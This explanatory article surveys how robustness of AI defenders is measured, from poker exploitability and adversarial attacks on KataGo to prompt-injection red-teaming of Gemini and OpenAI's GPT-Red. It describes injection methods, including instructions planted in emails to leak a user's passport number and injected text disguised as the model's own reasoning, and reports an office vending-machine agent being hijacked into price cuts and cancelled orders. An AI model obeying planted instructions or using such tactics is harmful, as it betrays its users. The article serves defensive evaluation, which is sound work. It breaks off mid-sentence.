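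The algorithm repeatedly plays two strategies against each other. At each decision it records regret, which is how much better each action would have done than the strategy's actual choices, and shifts probability towards the actions with positive regret. The computation took 1,579 passes through the game and ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

Finding the best response to a fixed poker strategy is much easier than finding an equilibrium. The exploiter knows how likely the strategy is to take each action with each hand, so at each decision it can calculate how likely each opposing hand is. It then works backwards from the end of the game, picking the action with the highest average payoff. But nobody could do this for a game of this size until Johanson and colleagues found a fast method in 2011.

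Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. No opponent, even one that nobody has built yet, can win more than that on average if the players take turns as dealer. On average, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 thousandths per game as dealer and loses at most 89.7 when its opponent deals. The value of the game to the dealer must lie between these two numbers, and the difference between them is the duality gap. The exploitability is half of this gap, apart from rounding.

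Bowling and colleagues also explain why they consider 0.986 small enough. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about five big blinds. Over that lifetime, even a perfect exploiter, who wins about one thousandth of a big blind per hand on average, would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

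Computing an exact best response also let Bowling and colleagues choose between the average and final strategies without guessing. As with other low-regret methods, the theory behind the usual form of the algorithm covers only the average strategy. They computed both, found the average more exploitable, and discarded it.

They also played Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they knew. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per game.

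| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris 2008 narrowly won a match against professional players, although a best response would have beaten it by 235 per game. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Hyperborean 2008 did, but was far more exploitable. A near-equilibrium opponent such as Cepheus does little to exploit a program's particular weaknesses, which only an opponent that prepares for that program finds. The attacker's equilibrium mixture in the filter game revealed nothing about the company's mistakes for the same reason.

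Against a chatbot in a one-round game, the attacker's best response is the prompt with the worst average outcome for the chatbot. Finding it exactly would require checking every prompt or having a way to rule out most of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰²⁴⁰ prompts of 2,048 tokens, and there is no known shortcut for language like the one for poker.

### Exact tests of trained networks

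Cepheus stores its strategy in a table with a separate entry for each decision, so its low exploitability is little evidence about how exploitable neural networks are. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured the exploitability of neural networks exactly. To do this, they wrote programs that quickly compute best responses in five hidden-information games: a form of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player can face 6 million to 27 million distinct situations in these games, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, which many earlier papers relied on.

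Size matters because small and large games test different abilities. In Leduc poker, a network sees the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn precise probabilities for each. In a large game, it has to play well in a vast number of situations it never saw in training, just as a chatbot has to handle unfamiliar prompts.

Rudolph and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to raise its expected payoff, with methods based on three older game-theoretic algorithms:

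- **Fictitious play** trains a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies.
- **Double oracle** keeps a list of policies for each player and solves the small game between the lists. It then trains a best response to that solution and adds it to the list. The version for neural networks is called PSRO.
- **Counterfactual regret minimization** is the family of algorithms that produced Cepheus.

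Many researchers had expected policy gradients to fail, because in simple games they tend to cycle or diverge. The study tried 50 settings for each of seven methods in each game. It then trained the best five again with new random seeds, bringing the total to about 7,000 runs. The policy-gradient methods generally had the lowest exploitability, and none of the others outperformed them. One of the best-performing methods was PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models.

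The settings made a large difference. Policy gradients did best with a much stronger reward for randomness than popular software uses by default, a coefficient of 0.05 to 0.2 instead of 0 to 0.01. This reward plays a similar role to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model, so that penalty may also help steady attack-defence training. It is not known how strong the penalty would have to be.

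The three policy-gradient methods also used one network for both players. La Malfa and colleagues argued that sharing weights limits attackers and defenders, but these methods still did best in this study. However, the two roles in a board game are more alike than attacking and defending a chatbot, and the study didn't test the same methods with separate networks.

Even the networks that did best were still far from equilibrium. One policy-gradient method had an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden Hex, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In a game without draws, 0.20 means a best-responding opponent wins 60 percent of the time. The best table-based methods got below 0.001 in both games.

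The random seed also mattered in another version of hidden Hex, where some PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with one seed and missed it with another. Developers therefore have to test the particular network they intend to deploy, because a good result for the method doesn't carry over to every run.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits on how far their ranking generalizes. Four of the five games resemble each other, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. They also stopped each run after 10 million steps, although more training would probably have helped every method.

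### Learned best responses

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute an exact best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) proposes training an opponent to approximate one, using reinforcement learning and letting it search ahead through possible moves. The paper tests this method on several games, including Go, where the opponent played against a copy of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by self-play.

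The learned opponent won 90 percent of its Go games against AlphaZero's network playing without searching ahead, and 65 percent when AlphaZero examined 800 positions before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that AlphaZero with that much search played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

*ApproxED* (2023) uses learned best responses to estimate exploitability during training and adjusts both players' strategies to lower the estimate. It did better than earlier methods in several games with continuous action spaces. However, a strategy may learn to lower the estimate without becoming less exploitable, because a learned response that misses certain weaknesses will underestimate the exploitability of any strategy that has them. An evaluator would therefore need to train a new response against the final strategy.

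### The Red Teaming Game

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports exploitability for language models. The attacker and defender both start from a 3-billion-parameter model and talk for three turns. The first attack comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker model writes the next two. A separate model, trained on safety data, scores how harmful each of the defender's responses is.

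The method follows the double-oracle pattern. It maintains growing populations of attackers and defenders and trains each new model with PPO. Ma and colleagues define exploitability as the sum of what the players could gain by switching to their best responses, which in a zero-sum game is the whole duality gap. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, which they take as a sign that the models had reached an approximate equilibrium.

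Exploitability is defined using the best response among all possible policies, but the method can use only the policies that PPO has found. An exact equilibrium between two populations has zero exploitability by their members by construction, so any remaining exploitability must come from newly trained models or from an inexact solution. The fall to 0.8 therefore means that the gains PPO found were shrinking, either because little gain was still possible or because PPO was failing to find larger gains that existed.

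The figure is hard to interpret as a measure of safety for other reasons too. It is in units of the harm model's score, so 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular attack success rate. It adds the attacker's possible gain to the defender's, so part of the fall may reflect a stronger attacker. It also describes a random mixture of models, so a developer who deployed only the latest defender would need to measure that defender separately.

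After 900 training steps, the defender was safer by the harm model's standard, with an average score that had moved into the harmless range and scores that varied less. But the theorem behind double oracle assumes exact best responses, and double oracle can need a very large number of rounds. In the exact tests by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO did poorly in three of the five games. To strengthen the evidence from the 0.8, someone could freeze the final mixture, train several new attackers with a much larger budget and report how harmful the responses became.

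### How adversaries beat KataGo

Go is a good test of whether self-play leads to a robust policy because it avoids several problems that affect chatbots. The rules determine who won, so the winner is never misjudged. Exactly one player wins, so the game is zero-sum. Perfect play exists in principle because the game is also finite and has no hidden information. By 2022, the best programs were far stronger than any person.

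A failure in Go shows how much a system can still lose after very successful self-play. It doesn't prove that safe chatbots are impossible, because Go is harder in one way. A Go player can't refuse a difficult position as a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search before each move is measured in visits. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and played increasingly strong opponents, first older versions of KataGo and then the latest version with more and more search.

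The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After a simple rule stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, and a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

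Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo without the patch.

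| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they are high for a program that searches so much. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. If the players alternate colours, a player at equilibrium wins at least half its games, so a program that loses 97 percent has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

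The adversary plays only legal moves. It can place stones or pass, but it can't otherwise alter the board or change what KataGo sees. These moves are all part of the game that self-play was meant to solve, so the adversary succeeded because KataGo's policy was far from equilibrium, not because the game left out a type of attack.

Ordinary competition would not have revealed this. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so a rating based on games against many opponents would place it far below KataGo. These results are a clear exception to some researchers' earlier claim that, among very strong players of real-world games, if A beats B and B beats C, then A will generally beat C.

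The weakness also extends beyond one network. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

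*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use.

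They then attacked each finished program. The last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing power used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | Program's visits | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
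| Same version, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same version and adversary as above | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same version and adversary as above | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Same program, different adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same program and adversary as above | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
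| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The transformer's training was short, which explains the 467 percent. Most of the adversary's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting it took less than the transformer's own training.)

An adversary's win rate below 50 percent doesn't by itself prove that the defender is exploitable, since even an equilibrium player may lose half its games. But these adversaries are otherwise weak at Go, and a strong player shouldn't lose 27 or 42 percent of its games to them.

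Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that Tseng and colleagues consider minor for a human player. One was a new kind of attack that induced the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, with disastrous results later in the game. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer confirmed that the attack on the transformer and another that had looked new still targeted rings.

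The nine-round defence is the closest of the three to methods such as MAGIC, and its training results looked good. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But each new adversary found another variation that KataGo had not learned to handle. KataGo wasn't forgetting old attacks, as it would have if the players were circling an equilibrium.

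These experiments also show that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, later beat every version, even when KataGo used heavy search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the three versions had been no more robust than the final version.

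The nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final program lost 66 percent of its games to the KataGo version it had started from, more than the 59 percent it lost to the best adversary in the table at that level of search. An exploitability test should therefore include strong ordinary opponents, because a defence that makes a system worse at its normal job can also make it easier to beat.

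The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training didn't help. Because exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a given win rate. A defence could be useful if that amount is large enough. This measure has the same limitation as a learned best response, though, because a successful attack shows only that an attacker needs no more computing power than that attack used, and someone may find another that needs less.

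Defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding enough different attacks was harder, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method called MADRID that may reduce the computation needed. It looks for many different situations in which a program plays badly, without training an adversary network.

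Changing the program's training could also help. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions it would not create. They suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash, the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego. Rudolph and colleagues later tested PSRO and a close relative of DeepNash in their five games, and neither produced less exploitable players than well-tuned self-play with policy gradients. Their networks and games were much smaller than those in Go, so the idea is still worth testing there.

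## How trained defences fare against attackers they were not trained on

KataGo's adversaries won with legal moves, so its training could in principle have prepared it for them. Once deployed, even a defender with zero exploitability in its training game could fail in two other ways. An attacker may do something that the game didn't allow, such as planting an instruction in a calendar entry when training covered only email. Or people may change their view of what counts as harm, so that an answer that scored well in training is now a failure. Only experiments can show how much protection carries over to these cases.

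### Image classifiers

Researchers have the longest experience with image classifiers. In 2018, Madry and colleagues framed the defender's problem as

min over θ of the average of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the attacker's change to the image, which can alter each colour value by at most a fixed amount.

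Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate robustness by attacking the classifier. A weak attack makes any defence look robust. According to *RobustBench*, which ranks defended classifiers, almost all the defences in a large study were less robust against a set of attacks called AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. Some defences disrupt the gradients that an attack follows without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. Adversarial training held up better, and the leading classifiers still use it.

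The main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a best robust accuracy of 71.1 percent, but it has only three entries and may be missing a better result. The same classifier labels about 93 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, so the attack raises its error rate from about 7 to 29 percent. A classifier from 2021 reached 66.1 percent robust accuracy, so progress has been slow. The 71.1 percent figure is an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it.

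In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe robustness to such small changes as a largely unsolved "toy" problem, and as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general. A second RobustBench ranking limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change a single colour value by about 127 levels, which exceeds the first ranking's limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels, which the first ranking allows, has an overall size of 1.74 and exceeds the second's limit. A classifier that withstands every change within one limit is therefore not guaranteed to withstand those within the other.

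### Gemini and the calendar

Language-model defences have had similar trouble with adaptive attackers, who design or train their attacks against the finished defence. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that such attackers had defeated twelve published defences.

Developers have published similar findings about their own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injections, which reach a model through material it retrieves rather than through the user's message. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarize an email in which the attacker has planted an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

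The researchers used automated attacks to find malicious texts that worked, then had a language model write thousands of variations. To get examples of good behaviour, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the planted instruction. They trained Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

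Shi and colleagues do not claim to reach an equilibrium, but their tests show what can happen when an attacker uses a method that was not included in training. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of new attacks on each model. Actor Critic writes readable attacks, as TAP does, while Beam Search adds a string of random tokens.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
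|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Training protected email better than the calendar against an attacker who can choose the most successful of the three attacks. The best attack's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent on email, but only from 100 to 94.6 percent on the calendar. The average over the three attacks does not show this difference, because it fell by 47 percentage points for both.

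Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than against new ones. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts with attacks built against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. These attacks worked 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks.

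Even the calendar test was fairly easy for the defender, because the training data came from the same attack methods. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training may also protect against unknown attacks, but that the amount of protection is "unquantifiable".

A much simpler defence did better in the calendar test. When the researchers added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent on Gemini 2.5. But the warning may also stop a model from sharing private information when the user wants it shared with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would do worse against more complicated attacks.

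They tested this warning and seven other add-on defences on Gemini 2.0 with all three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks designed against the defence did at least as well as attacks designed without it. In the other eight, the attacks designed without it did better, probably because the defence made successful attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of attack.

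### Whether more capable models are more robust

From early 2024, Shi and colleagues ran their attacks on successive versions of Gemini. The models became much more capable, but their resistance to injections didn't improve as much. Some of the models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, perhaps because they were also better at following planted ones. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have offset part of the benefit of its training. They also cite early evidence that capability helps when a model reasons deliberately about the risk.

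More capable models also make stronger attackers. OpenAI built its attacker model, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, and expects each more robust GPT model to help train a stronger attacker. OpenAI's successive models have become more robust, but they were also trained on attacks from increasingly strong attackers, so we can't tell from their improvement how robust greater capability alone would have made them.

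### Attackers that learn from each refusal

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives the attacker up to 15 attempts, where many tests give it only one. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, each of which gives the defender a job and lets the attacker control one piece of text. In one, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. After a failed attempt, the attacker reads the defender's response and tries again, while the defender has no memory of earlier attempts.

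Three commercial models played both roles in every combination, for a total of 945 contests. The table gives the percentage that the attackers won.

| Defender | After one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Two of these models would have had a perfect score if the test had allowed only one attempt. The attackers' success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so 15 isn't a natural limit.

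The attackers succeeded by learning from earlier attempts, not just by trying repeatedly. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that record also had 15 attempts each but won none of 36.

The defender did better when it could remember the conversation. On three scenarios, the attacker won 57 percent of contests against a defender that started afresh each time and 31 percent against one with memory. When Jain and colleagues adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, the attacker's success rate fell further, to 15 percent. In this test, an attacker who kept opening new chats was more dangerous than one who continued the same conversation, so long conversations are not always harder for a defender.

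Average rates also hid large differences between scenarios. In a larger test with Opus as the attacker, each defender faced 60 contests per scenario. When the task was to protect a password, the attacker won 38 contests against Opus, 14 against GPT-5.4 and 12 against Gemini. In the paper-acceptance scenario, it won none against Opus, one against GPT-5.4 and 47 against Gemini. An extra paragraph instructing defenders to trust the original task over later additions stopped every attack in the paper scenario but made no difference in the password scenario.

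Using several attackers uncovered more weaknesses than using one. Against Gemini, the best single attacker found 24 distinct inputs that worked, and all three attackers together found 53. The three together had three times as many contests, so part of the gain came from extra attempts.

Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario in the main test had only five contests, which is too few to rank the models reliably. The benchmark also doesn't compare the same model with and without adversarial training, so it can't show how much that training helped. It does show that a first-attempt score is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker will do.

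### OpenAI's results with GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published test of training an attacker and defenders together. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as the main reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. It can't change files that the user relies on for instructions, so the training game doesn't cover an attacker who gains access to them.

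In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The defender's training data also needs variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, because a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

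OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, the model it had hardened with GPT-Red, in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Injections people wrote for a 2025 competition | None |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Hard attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks left out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

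The last row comes closest to a test of what training left out. It includes agentic coding, where a model works with files and software tools, because OpenAI had excluded that field from GPT-5.6's injection training. It also includes the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had worked best on another model, so the failure rates are probably higher than for typical attacks. Some protection clearly carried over, but far less than one would expect from the 0.05 percent figure.

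The competition's old attacks may no longer be a hard test. When OpenAI gave GPT-Red the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for people. Rando and colleagues had earlier written that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. OpenAI says people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

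OpenAI's experiments also give some support to training both sides together. In a smaller study, researchers compared defenders trained against a learning attacker with defenders trained against fixed attackers. On held-out tests, the defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. This agrees with AdvGame's result on WildJailbreak, but MAGIC's experiment had the opposite result.

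Training has worked very well against some known attacks. An early version of GPT-Red learned to disguise planted text as the defender's reasoning, which made the defender treat the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded about 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4 percent of the time against GPT-5.6.

OpenAI still describes robustness as "far from solved" and says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for prohibited content. Its newer models still fail more often on indirect attacks than on direct ones. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which means it failed to resist about one indirect injection in 35. Agents that read email and web pages are exposed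 to indirect attacks.

### When the definition of harm changes

A defender fails an injection test if it follows an instruction from someone who has no authority to give it, and fails a jailbreak test if it gives a user dangerous help. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could pass every jailbreak test and still fail injection tests, because an injected instruction can involve an action that is harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email.

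GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that figure was a poor measure of its general safety. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it refused only 59 percent of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 91.5 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses classifiers outside the model, so its products may block many of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

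If developers change what counts as a harmful response after training, the best-trained defenders can suffer most. At MAGIC's subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender always gives a response with the highest possible score. Suppose the highest-scoring response to a question about computer security is a detailed explanation, and the developers later decide that such explanations are too dangerous. The equilibrium defender then fails on that question every time, while a less thoroughly trained one might sometimes give a vaguer, safer answer.

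Whether a response is acceptable sometimes depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. In the safety theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, each pair of prompt and response has a single score, so the user's status would have to be part of the prompt.

Even a simple rule can be ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender must never output "emojis, symbols, or pictograms", and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counts Chinese characters as a violation, although whoever wrote the rule may have had only emojis in mind. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. If the developers corrected the check, some of the attacker's wins would no longer count, even though the defender had not changed.

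Rando and colleagues mention the more hopeful view that stopping jailbreaks may be simpler than making image classifiers robust. A classifier has to label every image correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context. That would help if developers could specify the behaviour and keep the specification fixed. But Rando and colleagues argue that harm in language is subjective and depends on context, so specifying the behaviour is a large part of the problem.

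### What an attack costs

A defence without any guarantee can still be worth having if it makes attacks difficult enough. OpenAI takes this view of its Atlas browser because it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Counting attempts is one way to measure the effort an attack takes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan for strong prompt injection attacks. The last column shows the results we would expect if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

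| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly with extra attempts than expected from the single-attempt rate, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others, but an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeds more often than not. Evaluators need to measure success at several numbers of attempts because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

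Safeguards outside the model can also make attacks less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures from an Anthropic system card of February 2026 for a model operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1 percent. Anthropic, which trains Claude with reinforcement learning to resist injections, has written that a success rate of 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk".

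Counting attempts on the live system can miss most of an attacker's work. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then used what it had learned on the real agent, so a limit on failed attempts against the real agent would have done little to stop it. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

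Attacks on undefended models are cheap. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same text could work in most conversations, so an attacker could spread that cost over many victims.

Defenders use far more computing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 graphics processor. OpenAI also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again, which shortens the time an attacker can use each one.

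Changing the model can make old attacks much less effective. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67 percent worked again on the same model, but only 12 percent worked on other models. The success rate of old attacks on Gemini similarly fell from 92 to 18 percent. The attacker then has to search for new attacks, so the benefit of retraining depends on how much harder that search is.

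For Gemini, the effect of training varied widely with the attack method. In the calendar scenario, Beam Search needed about 125,000 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.0, and it found no successful attack on Gemini 2.5. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.0 and only 2,160 on Gemini 2.5. Those attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 94.6 percent on Gemini 2.5, so the lower query count doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 was easier to attack. But there is no sign in these figures that training made TAP need more queries.

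## Stating a claim that the evidence supports

No developer has shown that a chatbot is at equilibrium, so a robustness claim has to rest on tests, or on proofs about a limited set of inputs. A developer can word one in five steps:

1. Name the system that people will use, including its filters, instructions and sampling settings.
2. Define a failure, and say who or what judged the responses.
3. Describe the attacker: what it could change, what it knew about the defender, how many attempts it had and whether it learned from them.
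4. Give the result with its unit, since a rate per response differs from a rate per request or per attack campaign.
5. Choose the strongest type of claim that the evidence supports, and list the attacks that the tests left out.

The table lists the types from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What the developer must show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on named attacks | The attacks, the number of attempts and the judge's accuracy | All other attacks, including variations on these |
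| Lower bound on exploitability | An attacker trained against the frozen defender, its search budget and a fresh measurement of its success | How well a better search would do |
| Statistical bound for an attack distribution | Independent random samples from that distribution, with the number fixed in advance | Other distributions, and failures too rare for the sample |
| Certificate for a set of inputs | A proof that covers every input in the set | Inputs outside the set |
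| Exact exploitability | A best response calculated over the whole game | Whatever the game omits or the judge gets wrong |

Researchers have established the last type of claim for two-player limit poker, but not for chatbots. A lower bound on exploitability ranks above a score on ready-made attacks because the bound comes from an attacker that prepared for the particular defender being tested.

### Success rates and failed searches

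Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for GCG. The study counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, but gave GCG only one response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, 83 percent of the requests worked at least once.

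The unit can also be unclear within one result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2 percent) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

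When a search finds nothing, its value as evidence depends on how often the same search would have succeeded against an unsafe model. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (0.9/0.1). If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely (0.15/0.1) and would be weak evidence. Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running their attacker on a model they know to be vulnerable, but according to Kaur, almost none report it.

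### What 3,000 clean tests show

If a system fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes all 3,000 tests, the limit on its failure rate is 0.0998 percent, or about 1 in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. The chance that the system is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

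The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. As Kaur points out, finding no failures under one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the developer can show how the two are related.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent is not low for an attacker who can keep trying. With 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

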